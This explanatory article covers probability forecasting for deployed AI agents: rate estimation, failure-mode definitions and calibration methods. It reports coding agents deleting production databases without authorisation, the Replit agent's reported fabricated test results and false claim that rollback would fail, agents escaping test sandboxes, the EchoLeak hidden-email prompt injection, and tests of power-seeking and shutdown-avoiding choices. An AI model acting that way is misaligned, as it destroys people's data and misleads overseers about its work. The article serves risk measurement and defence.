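# Risk forecasts for deployed AI agents: probability, severity, mitigations and calibration

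## What a risk forecast for a deployed AI agent says

A risk forecast for a deployed AI agent estimates how likely the agent is to fail in a particular way over a stated amount of use, and how bad that failure would be. It also lists the protections in place against that failure. Nuclear engineers and aviation regulators have used such estimates for decades, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice as still in its infancy for AI.

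An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools that can change files, accounts or other systems. A coding agent, for instance, reads a company's code, edits it, runs the tests and may release the result. A person usually reads a chatbot's wrong answer before anything happens and can discard it, whereas an agent can act on a wrong conclusion within a second. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that agents' failures can do more harm because people have fewer chances to intervene.

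In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses, deleted the production database (the live data that customers depend on) and its backups with a single API call to the company's cloud provider. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion took nine seconds, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage.

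Few agent actions appear to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude classified about 80% of them as coming from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, including minor actions such as emailing a customer. But 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 actions, and one can be enough to lose a database. Forecasting is worthwhile because agents are used heavily enough for rare failures to matter.

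### Kaplan and Garrick's three questions

Much of risk analysis rests on a definition proposed in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which used nuclear power as one of its main examples. Kaplan and Garrick argued that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. They described each possible mishap as a triplet (s, p, x), where s is the scenario, p its probability and x the damage, and defined risk as the full list of triplets.

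A common shortcut is to multiply probability by consequence. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* describes the result as an expected value, for example in euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick found this misleading and preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. A 1-in-2 chance of losing $1,000 and a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing $1 million both have an expected loss of $500, but a small company could easily absorb the smaller loss and might not survive the larger one.

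They also separated two ideas that are both called probability. A frequency is how often something happens over repeated trials, such as an agent's failure rate (the number of failures divided by the amount of use), and someone can measure it, at least in principle. A probability, in their usage, is a degree of belief, such as "There is a 39% chance of this happening next year." Forecasters rarely know the true frequency, so Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition replaces the single number p with a probability distribution over the possible frequencies.

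Critics of an earlier reactor safety study had complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added a category, "other", for every scenario nobody had thought of. Its probability can be estimated like that of any listed scenario, starting from the evidence that no such event has happened yet. For an AI agent, a low probability of deleting data covers only one scenario on the list and doesn't imply a low probability of leaking passwords.

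### The parts of a forecast

The running example is an invented company that gives a coding agent 50,000 tasks a year. The failure mode, or the specific way the agent can go wrong, is deleting production data without authorisation. A complete forecast for this company has eight parts.

| Part | Entry for the invented company |
|---|---|
| System and configuration | The coding agent, with its model version, instructions, tools and permissions |
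| Failure mode | Deleting production data without authorisation |
| Exposure | 50,000 tasks |
| Time period | One year, with start and end dates |
| Severity threshold | Any such deletion; separately, a deletion that the company cannot recover from |
| Mitigations assumed | The permissions and backups in place at the start, unchanged during the year |
| Probability and its uncertainty | 99% for at least one deletion and 39% for at least one unrecoverable deletion, with a range for the failure rate behind both |
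| Resolution rule | A deletion counts if the company's logs show that the agent made it and that nobody had authorised it |

Drop any one of these and some later dispute has no answer.

A risk forecast needs to specify the agent's configuration, because if it names only the model, nobody can tell whether a given failure falls under it. The system that deleted the PocketOS database, for example, was Claude Opus 4.6 running inside Cursor, with working access to a cloud provider. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) goes further and ties evidence to the exact configuration that produced it, since the evidence may no longer hold when someone changes the prompt, the model, a tool or the workflow. For forecasting purposes, a company that switches models in June has a new agent for the rest of the year.

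If a failure mode is vague, such as "data problems", two honest reviewers can count different events. The words "without authorisation" are needed because companies often delete production data on purpose. Few people would dispute counting the case that Fortune (2025) reported, in which an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database during a freeze that was supposed to block every change to production systems.

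Estimating a failure rate requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, as well as a count of failures. Pan and his co-authors analyse records of disengagements, in which a self-driving car left autonomous mode, from four companies' tests on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Zoox's rate per 1,000 miles was about seven times as high (0.593 against 0.083). Collections of agent failures also need exposure data to yield rates. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events and rules out using them to estimate failure rates. The exposure also has to be that of the deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that developers may test a system on thousands or even millions of inputs before release, and that the system may then receive billions.

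A forecast needs a time period even when the number of tasks is known, because the period sets the closing date. Without one, a forecast of "at least one deletion" can never turn out wrong, since a deletion could still happen later. The period also changes the probability. For the invented company, 99% over a year corresponds to about 34% over a month of equal use.

Severity is how bad the consequences are, and the threshold is how bad they must be for a failure to count. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, a coding agent erased the production database of DataTalks.Club, which runs a course platform, and the cloud host restored the data within 24 hours. In another deletion, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, months of work reportedly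 vanished and the show could not air. People could disagree about whether the DataTalks.Club case meets a threshold of "serious data loss", but it falls short of a threshold of unrecoverable loss because the data was restored.

Mitigations are measures that make a failure rarer or its consequences smaller, and the risk that remains once they are in place is the residual risk. Suppose a forecaster assumed that the agent could not reach the backups, and an administrator later gave it the password to them. If the agent then deleted data that could not be recovered, the administrator's decision would be more to blame than the forecast. If nobody had written the assumption down, no one could tell which was more at fault. After the DataTalks.Club database was deleted, its owner added more backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection but did not change the agent, so even a complete description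 of the agent would not include these mitigations.

Nobody can check a probability stated only as "unlikely" or "significant". Murray and colleagues make this argument for numbers in general. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and the yearly figures stay flat, a reviewer can see that something was wrong with the model. Even with a precise probability, such as 39%, one outcome seldom shows whether the forecast was good. That takes many forecasts and a test of calibration, which checks whether events given a 39% chance happen about 39% of the time.

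The last part of a forecast is the resolution rule, which sets out how to decide whether the event has happened. The forecaster has to fix this rule in advance. Otherwise, the people judging the forecast will decide what counts after the fact, often with a stake in the answer. For example, a vendor and a customer may well disagree about whether an agent with valid credentials and a vague instruction acted without authorisation, so the forecaster should define unauthorised action before either has lost anything.

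### Benchmark scores, capability thresholds and safety cases

Developers publish several other kinds of statement about agents that people can mistake for risk forecasts.

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that an agent completes. It measures capability and can miss damage the agent does along the way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 agent runs on software, computer-use and science tasks, including the runs that had passed. None of these actions was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. The benchmark scored the run as solved. A company therefore can't estimate its chance of losing data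 from the pass rate alone. It can't use 65 in 2,518 as the estimate either, because benchmark tasks are a different mix from any one company's work and a single run can contain several unsafe actions.

AI companies' safety frameworks rely heavily on capability thresholds, which require a company to add particular protections if its model can do some dangerous thing. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model and argues against treating them as its output, which should be expressed in units of likelihood and harm. Aviation has a threshold on risk: the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. That limit specifies a failure mode, a unit of exposure and a rate. The invented company likewise needs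 to estimate how likely its agent is to delete a database and how much harm that would cause, because any agent with the right permissions is able to delete one.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Touzet and colleagues note that safety cases do not aim to estimate how likely or how severe harms are. A forecast that a failure is 99% likely can be excellent, but a safety case that reached the same figure would need to explain very well why the failure does not matter. A forecast can serve as evidence in a safety case. Some researchers also assign probabilities to the claims in a safety case, but the conclusion then requires extremely high confidence in every claim that supports it. If ten independent claims are each 99% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true is about 90%.

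None of this determines whether a company should accept a 39% chance of permanently losing data. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation. In their view, a rational person accepts a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and the risk is still unacceptable if there is a less risky way to get the same benefits.

### From a failure rate to a probability

The invented company's forecaster starts from a failure rate of 1 deletion per 10,000 tasks. In practice, this rate would have to come from tests or past use. Over 50,000 tasks a year, the expected number of deletions is 50,000 ÷ 10,000, or 5.

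Getting from there to a probability takes one more step. If the chance of a deletion in a single task is r, the chance of getting through that task without one is 1 − r. If the tasks are independent, the chance of getting through all n of them is (1 − r) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − r)^n. When r is small this is very nearly exp(−r × n), where exp is the exponential function. Whatever remains is the chance of at least one failure:

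P(at least one) = 1 − exp(−rate × exposure)

For the company, the probability of no deletions during the year is exp(−5), or about 0.007, so at least one deletion is 99% likely. The same formula works with hours or tool calls, as long as the rate and the exposure use the same unit.

Now suppose that one deletion in ten is unrecoverable. The expected number of unrecoverable deletions is then 0.5 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. The chance is below 50% because the expected number counts every deletion in years that have more than one. There is a 30% chance of exactly one and a 9% chance of two or more.

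These percentages are only as accurate as the estimated rate. The 39% would fall to about 10% if the true rate were five times lower, and rise to about 92% if the rate were five times higher. The forecast should therefore include a range for the rate.

The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant and that failures are independent. A changing rate is easier to handle than dependent failures. In the California data, Cruise's disengagements per mile fell by about 7% a month. A forecaster who expects a similar decline can multiply each month's rate by that month's exposure, add the results and put the total into the same formula.

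Dependence between failures causes larger errors. Rahman and colleagues found that, within a single run, a software agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Counting failed tasks instead of failed steps avoids this problem, since a task with five wrong steps counts once. But separate tasks can also share a cause of failure, such as a password with too much access, and Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model may fail together. The self-driving records give a rough idea of how far real data can depart from the formula. If failures were independent and followed the fitted trend, a standard measure of scatter would be about 1. Pan and colleagues found values near 1 for Cruise and Zoox, but 2.0 for Waymo and 3.0 for Pony AI.

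Clustering doesn't change the expected number of incidents, but it lowers the chance of having at least one. If the invented company's deletions always came in bursts of five, with one burst a year on average, it would still expect 5 deletions a year, but the chance of any deletion that year would drop from 99% to 63%. The company would have more years without deletions, but some years would be much worse.

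## Defining failure modes so that they can be counted

The invented company's failure rate of 1 deletion per 10,000 tasks depends on what its forecaster counts as a deletion. Suppose the agent deletes three tables during one task and an engineer restores them an hour later. From the same logs, one reviewer could count three deletions, another could count one, and a third could count none because the company lost nothing.

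### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard engineering method for listing the ways a system can fail. Reliability engineers developed it in the late 1950s to study malfunctions in military systems. Engineers using it go through a system part by part and write down how each part can fail, what would cause the failure, and how it would affect that part and the whole system. For a coding agent's database access, one failure mode is deleting the wrong database. A possible cause is a password that works for both the test database and the live one, and the effect on the whole system is an outage for customers.

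The current international standard covers software and human actions as well as hardware, according to BSI's *Failure modes and effects analysis*. An analysis can list the controls already in place, and some versions rank the failures by priority.

Pan and colleagues adapted the method to AI in 2026 and sorted failures into four levels:

- Technical component: the model, its data or the supporting software goes wrong, as when a model makes a false prediction or a connected service changes its data format.
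- Operational loop: the agent's cycle of reading, planning and acting breaks down, even if each output looks plausible. The agent may pick the wrong tool, skip a check or retry without limit.
- Agentic conduct: the agent exceeds its authority or breaks rules on honesty, privacy, safety or oversight.
- Network and governance: the failure comes from how several agents work together or how people oversee them, as when a critical fact drops out while one agent briefs the next.

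A loop failure occurs when an agent doesn't run its checks or stop when it should. A conduct failure occurs when an agent does something it doesn't have permission to do. An agent could run every check and still delete a database it had no authority to touch.

For each failure mode, Pan and colleagues list causes, warning signs and controls. Three of their twelve rows, slightly shortened, read as follows.

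| Failure mode | Level | Typical causes | Warning signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | Loop, conduct | Ambiguous procedures, excess permissions, mistaken target, no way to undo | Actions outside the task's scope, access to credentials, attempted destructive commands | Minimal permissions, an independent check on actions, human confirmation, rollback |
| Poisoned or outdated memory | Loop | Stored notes that never expire, no way to resolve conflicts between them | Reuse of old notes, unsupported statements that keep coming back | Filters on what enters memory, expiry, a veto on contradictions |
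| Failure to contain an agent during a test | Conduct, governance | Reduced safeguards, an unintended route out, test targets that overlap with real ones | Traffic leaving the test environment, changed privileges, probing of live systems | Verified targets, lists of permitted destinations, automatic isolation |

Deleting production data belongs in the first row. The invented company can use the list to decide what to inspect, but the list doesn't specify how to count failures. "Unsafe actions" would cover both a deleted database and a message sent to the wrong person, and at least six of the twelve modes span more than one level.

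A single event can involve failures at all four levels. In some cybersecurity evaluations, agents have escaped their test environments and affected real systems. Pan and colleagues divide such a case into a component failure (the agent found a route out), a loop failure (it carried on past the boundary), a conduct failure (it changed real systems without authority) and a governance failure (oversight of the test was weak). Someone counting by level would record this one event as four failures. The levels are more useful after an incident, when each one indicates a different repair.

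### What counts as one incident

In Kumar and colleagues' Agent Incident Registry, each record stands for one event, one attack campaign, one coordinated advisory or one distinct vulnerability, regardless of the number of articles, victims or downloads. Merging reports of the same event removed 115 of the 602 candidates. A later attack that exploits an already recorded vulnerability gets a separate record only if it has its own source and raises its own question about harm.

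Each record also indicates whether the agent acted, the AI system was the target, a person acted on the system's output, or someone only got a response from the system. If an agent fetches a file that no person chose to fetch, the agent acted.

Another field separates realised harm from demonstrated capability. Harm is realised only when a real party suffers a consequence, so a working attack on a live product doesn't qualify by itself. A research demonstration can qualify, as in one registry record where a demonstration ran code on the machines of 16 users who had not consented.

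The Replit case from July 2025 is fairly easy to classify under these rules. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's agent when it deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune reported. Although the agent ran several consequential commands without approval for each, and the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists five reports, the case is one record under the registry's rules, in which the agent acted and caused realised harm. The agent reportedly also fabricated test results and data, but someone forecasting deletions would count the fabrications under a different failure mode.

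The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data manually. The case therefore counts as a recoverable deletion, though a reviewer who trusted the agent's account would have classified it as unrecoverable. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones. After such a change, the same command might delete only test data and fall outside the definition.

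The Microsoft 365 Copilot case has no known victims. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes an attack called EchoLeak, built by researchers at the security company Aim Security. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot reads it and pulls sensitive data out of internal files without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customer. Kumar and colleagues code the case as demonstrated capability, even though a paper about it has "real-world" in its title.

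EchoLeak is a failure mode that forecasters can list, but it adds nothing to the count of incidents because no victim has been documented. That absence is weaker evidence that no one was harmed than it would be for deletions. People soon notice a missing database, whereas this attack hid the source of its instructions, and Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw after learning of it. It is also unclear how to measure exposure. According to Goldman, Copilot scans emails in the background, which suggests counting emails received. According to Kumar and colleagues, Copilot retrieves the email during an interaction that the user started, which suggests counting requests to Copilot.

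Two people can apply the same written rules differently. Kumar and colleagues had a second reviewer check every record, but that reviewer could see the existing labels, so they report no measure of agreement. They marked the "who acted" label as debatable in 113 of 487 records. Depending on how they settled those cases, the share of agent-acted records with realised harm ranged from 27% to 42%. A company can test its own definition more strictly by having two reviewers independently count failures in the same logs and comparing their counts.

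### Mechanisms and double counting

Security teams often start instead from a list of mechanisms, or ways in which things go wrong. In December 2025, OWASP, a community that publishes guidance on software security, released a list of ten risks for AI agents (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). The entries include goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privileges, memory poisoning, cascading failures and rogue agents. One event can involve several of these mechanisms.

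Sotiropoulos and colleagues give EchoLeak as an example of goal hijacking and the Replit case as an example of rogue agents. They call the risks "not theoretical" without separating attacks that had victims from attacks that researchers had only shown to work. A list meant to guide defences can reasonably combine the two, since a company should block a working attack before anyone uses it, but a count of incidents should separate them.

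The mechanisms overlap considerably. When Kumar and colleagues matched the OWASP list to their registry, they assigned 964 codes to 451 records, and 350 of those records received more than one. Under their rules, tool misuse means using a legitimate tool unsafely within the privileges granted, while a rogue agent acts outside its intended function or authorised scope. The Replit agent had working access to the database but had been told not to change anything, so a reviewer could defend either code.

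Suppose the invented company's forecaster estimates one rate for tool misuse and another for rogue behaviour, and every deletion fits both definitions. Adding the two rates counts each deletion twice, giving 10 expected deletions a year when the true figure is 5. The forecast for unrecoverable deletions then rises from 0.5 to 1 a year, and the forecast chance of at least one rises from 39% to 63%.

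To avoid this, the forecaster can count each event once, by its outcome, and tag it with the mechanisms involved. The tags can overlap, so their counts should not be added together. The company's two forecasts, 99% and 39%, should not be added either, because every unrecoverable deletion is also a deletion.

### How broad a failure mode should be

GovTech's *Risks of agentic systems*, guidance from the Singapore government's technology agency, uses only three failure modes: agent failure, external manipulation, and malfunction of a tool or resource. Its examples of agent failure include a customer service agent that refunds every complaint without checking it, and a code reviewer that recommends a function that doesn't exist. The refunds cost money immediately, while a programmer would probably notice the missing function the first time they ran the code. A single rate for "agent failure"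 could fall because minor mistakes became rarer, even as serious ones became more common. GovTech also lists the resulting hazards separately and keeps a register of 46 more specific risks.

Very narrow modes have the opposite problem. If the forecaster split the invented company's 5 expected deletions evenly among ten modes, such as "deletes a customer table while fixing a login bug", each mode would have an expected count of 0.5 a year and a 61% chance of not occurring in a given year. If the true rate were five times lower, that chance would be 90%, so a year without such a deletion would be only weak evidence for the lower rate.

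Unrecoverable deletions already have an expected count of only 0.5, but the company still needs a forecast for them because they matter most. Within a year, it can check the broader forecast of 5 deletions. To check the share that are unrecoverable, it can wait longer or pool its records with those of similar companies.

Dividing the list more finely can also change the estimates. In *Fault trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this using fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. They found that people judged a branch to be more important when they saw it as two branches. Splitting deletions into ten kinds might therefore make deletion seem more likely than it did as a single entry, even with no new evidence.

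### Failures nobody has named

Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category covers scenarios missing from the list, but people tend to give it too little probability. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students estimated how often different problems stop a car from starting. Students who saw six named causes put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw only three of the six. To account for the missing causes, this group should have put about 46.8% under "other", six times as much as the first group, but it put only twice as much. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did almost as badly. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) also found that people did not move the full probability of missing branches to "other".

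Past accidents offer a rough alternative to intuition. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compared predicted risks with later experience:

- Just before the Space Shuttle's 25th flight, which ended in the Challenger disaster, the actual risk was about 5 times what a detailed analysis at the time would have predicted.
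- Nuclear reactor cores melted 4 to 10 times as often as an early US study had predicted.
- Across 19 families of launch vehicles, about 28% of early launches failed, against a long-run average of about 7%.

The gap depended on how new the technology was. The Delta rocket grew out of an earlier design whose faults engineers had mostly found, so its initial risk was close to the known risk. For the vehicles Benjamin and colleagues examined, the probability of loss typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each problem that came up.

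These ratios may not carry over to coding agents, but they give a forecaster a starting point. Suppose unrecoverable deletion is the only severe failure on the invented company's list, and the company expects 0.5 a year. If failures missing from the list add another 0.5, the expected total is 1 a year, and the chance of at least one severe failure in a year is 63%. If the total is five times the listed risk, as it was for the Shuttle, the expected total is 2.5 and the chance is 92%. An agent with a long record on similar work would justify a smaller reserve than one with a new model and new tools.

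The forecaster should state this reserve separately from the 39% for unrecoverable deletions, so that others can check the deletion forecast against the number of deletions. But some surprises come from named failures. Before the two Shuttle disasters, engineers knew that seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated the danger. For a named failure such as deletion, the forecaster should account for this kind of error in the range around its rate.

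The "other" category needs a resolution rule too. Nobody can describe the mechanism in advance, so the rule has to describe the outcome, such as any permanent loss the agent causes by a mechanism not on the list.

### The definition for the invented company

An unauthorised deletion of production data occurs when the company's coding agent, during a task, removes or overwrites live data that customers or staff depend on, without prior approval from someone with authority over that data. The forecaster sets the following rules before the year begins.

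- **Data:** Test copies do not count. Deleting a backup alone does not count either, although it may make a later deletion unrecoverable.
- **Who acted:** The agent must have carried out the deletion itself. If it suggests a command and an employee runs it, the event belongs to another failure mode. A deletion that an attacker tricks the agent into making does count, because the company loses the data either way.
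- **Authorisation:** The approval must identify the data. A valid password or an instruction to "clean up the database" is not enough. If someone approves the deletion of one table and the agent deletes two, the second is unauthorised.
- **Attempts:** A deletion that a control blocks does not count. The company records it as a near miss.
- **Counting unit:** A task counts once, however many tables the agent deletes during it. Two tasks count as two even if they share a cause, because the company measures exposure in tasks.
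- **Unrecoverable:** A deletion is unrecoverable if the company has tried to restore the data and some of it is still missing 30 days later. The agent's own statement about recovery is not evidence.
- **Timing:** A deletion belongs to the year in which it happened. The count closes 30 days after the year ends, so that a deletion on the last day gets the full time for recovery.
- **Evidence:** Two reviewers read the logs separately and settle any differences under these rules. A deletion counts only if the logs show that the agent made it and that nobody had authorised it. If the logs leave either point open, the reviewers mark the case as unresolved, and the company publishes the number of such cases beside the main count.

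## Estimating failure rates from tests and past use

Once the invented company has set its counting rules, it can measure how often its agent deletes data. Suppose it runs the agent on 20,000 test tasks that closely resemble its real work, in a copy of its systems where deletions do no harm. Two reviewers read the logs and find 2 unauthorised deletions. That is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the rate used in the 99% and 39% forecasts.

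### How much two failures reveal

Two is a small count, and luck could easily have made it zero or four. The usual model for counts of rare, independent events is the Poisson distribution. If a test produces m failures on average, the chance that it produces exactly k is

P(k) = exp(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

where k! is 1 × 2 × … × k, and 0! is 1. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, then m is 2 for this test. Even so, the chance of seeing exactly two failures is only 27%. There is a 14% chance of seeing none and another 14% chance of seeing four or more.

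The forecaster knows the count but not the rate, so they look for the values of m that could plausibly have produced 2 failures. At m = 7.22, the chance of seeing 2 or fewer is 2.5%, so larger values are implausible. At m = 0.242, the chance of seeing 2 or more is 2.5%, so smaller values are implausible too. Dividing both limits by 20,000 gives a 95% interval of about 0.12 to 3.6 failures per 10,000 tasks, or 0.6 to 18 deletions a year. If the model is right, intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

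Statisticians call this interval exact because it uses the Poisson probabilities directly. A common shortcut, the count plus or minus about twice its square root, works well for large counts. Here it would give −0.8 to 4.8 failures, which has an impossible lower end and a much too low upper end.

The next table shows what the invented company would gain from a longer test. The estimated rate is 1 in 10,000 in every row.

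| Test result | 95% interval, failures per 10,000 tasks | Deletions in a year of 50,000 tasks | Chance of at least one unrecoverable deletion in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 20,000 | 0.12 to 3.6 | 0.6 to 18 | 6% to 84% |
| 10 in 100,000 | 0.48 to 1.8 | 2.4 to 9.2 | 21% to 60% |
| 100 in 1,000,000 | 0.81 to 1.2 | 4.1 to 6.1 | 33% to 46% |

The relative width of the interval depends on the number of failures, so a company needs a longer test to estimate a safer agent's failure rate with the same relative precision. The last column also assumes that one deletion in ten is unrecoverable. Two failures are too few to establish that share, so it would have to come from practice restores of the backups or from expert estimates.

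The same arithmetic works for past use. If the agent has already done real work with the same model and permissions, the company can count deletions in its own logs, which reflect the real mix of tasks. But every failure in those logs affected live data, and the company is likely to change the agent or its permissions after a bad one and then has to restart the count.

### When a test finds no failures

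If the 20,000 test tasks had produced no deletions, the estimated rate would be zero, which nobody should believe of an agent that has permission to delete things. The forecaster can still work out how high the true rate could be.

As in the yearly forecast, the chance of n tasks without a failure at a rate of r is about exp(−r × n). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is down to 5%:

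exp(−r × n) = 0.05, so r × n = −ln(0.05) = 2.996, so r ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three. After 20,000 tasks without a failure, the upper bound is 3 in 20,000, or 1.5 in 10,000. At that rate the company would have 7.5 deletions a year, more than the 5 it expects now. (The rule gives a one-sided bound. For a two-sided interval like those in the table, the upper end would be about 3.7 ÷ n.)

The rule also shows how much testing a strong claim requires. To be 95% confident that the chance of any deletion in a year is below 5%, the company would need to establish a failure rate below about 1 in 975,000 tasks. That would take about 2.9 million test tasks without a failure, equal to 58 years of its normal workload.

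### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

A test that records only whether each task failed doesn't show how likely each task was to fail. Two queries can both get a safe answer, though one would get a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this difference to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing. The paper's term for the chance that a query produces a particular behaviour is the query's "elicitation probability".

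From these probabilities they define several measures of risk. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in a deployment. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. If p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of the n queries, then

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

When all the probabilities are small, this is approximately 1 − exp(−rate × exposure), with the average elicitation probability as the rate. Aggregate risk can therefore be high even if no single query is likely to fail. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

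The difficulty is that a large deployment will include queries riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues estimate how much riskier by extending the pattern among the riskiest test queries:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query, say 1,000 of them, and rank the results.
2. Convert the ten highest into scores, where score = −log(−log p).
3. Plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. This share is 1 in 1,000 for the top query and 10 in 1,000 for the tenth.
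4. Fit a straight line through the ten points, extend it to a share of 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values approach one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises, so they call this the Gumbel-tail method.

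In a made-up example, the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10^−6), and the riskiest has 1 in 10,000 (10^−4). Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% therefore multiplies the exponent by two-thirds. If the trend follows a straight line, each further factor of ten multiplies it by two-thirds again, giving 10^−2.7 for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 10^−1.8, or about 1 in 60, for the riskiest of 100,000.

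Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries, which amounts to a log-normal model.

| Measure | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
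| Average error in worst-query risk | Factor of about 50 | Factor of about 250 |
| Share of forecasts of worst-query risk that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error in aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | Factor of about 20 | Factor of about 300 |

The Gumbel-tail forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That is accurate enough to tell a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-hundred problem, but it would be of little help to the invented company. If its rate of unrecoverable deletions could be ten times lower or higher, its 39% estimate could be anything from 5% to 99%. The method's main advantage over the baseline is that it makes fewer underestimates, which matter more than overestimates when deciding whether a release is safe.

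To save computation, Jones and colleagues also used a stand-in for harm in most of these experiments. They calculated the chance that a model would produce one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, although it could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they instead sampled at least 100 answers per query, and in 75% of cases they correctly forecast whether any query would have an elicitation probability above 50%.

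Jones and colleagues have more limited evidence about agents. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and then asked it to choose between two actions. One of these, the bad action, showed a trait such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad action were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively, in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad action the more likely choice. But the model only picked an option and never used a tool, and the researchers caution that its answers might not match its behaviour on more open-ended prompts.

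They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, so they did not study what happens when users' requests change. They suggest building tests from past use or a small trial release, but this helps only while future use resembles the past.

### Measuring rare failures with fewer samples

The models in those experiments date from 2024. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) directly estimates how often a model gives any harmful answer to a query, instead of using the fixed sentences.

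Their first experiment shows why a single answer per request is a poor test. They put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without trying to trick them into answering. When they took only the most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The order of the models also changed, and Llama-3.1-8B eventually answered more requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, although both started at 1.6%.

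Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, an established technique for rare events. They made an unsafe copy of each model by adjusting its internal activity while it ran, in the direction that makes refusals less likely. The copy gives harmful answers often, and they corrected for this by weighting each one:

estimated probability = average of (h × chance of this answer from the original model ÷ chance of this answer from the unsafe copy)

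Here h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely than the copy to give each of those 50. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones. Across their tests, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling did. The estimate becomes unreliable if the copy is so unsafe that its answers are very unlike the original's, because a few answers then carry most of the weight.

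The researchers then used another AI model to reword each request in 25 ways, without optimizing the wording to elicit harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of answering one request about spreading xenophobia harmfully, but a 28% chance for the most harmful rewording. A forecaster who tests only one wording of each task could therefore miss nearly all of the risk.

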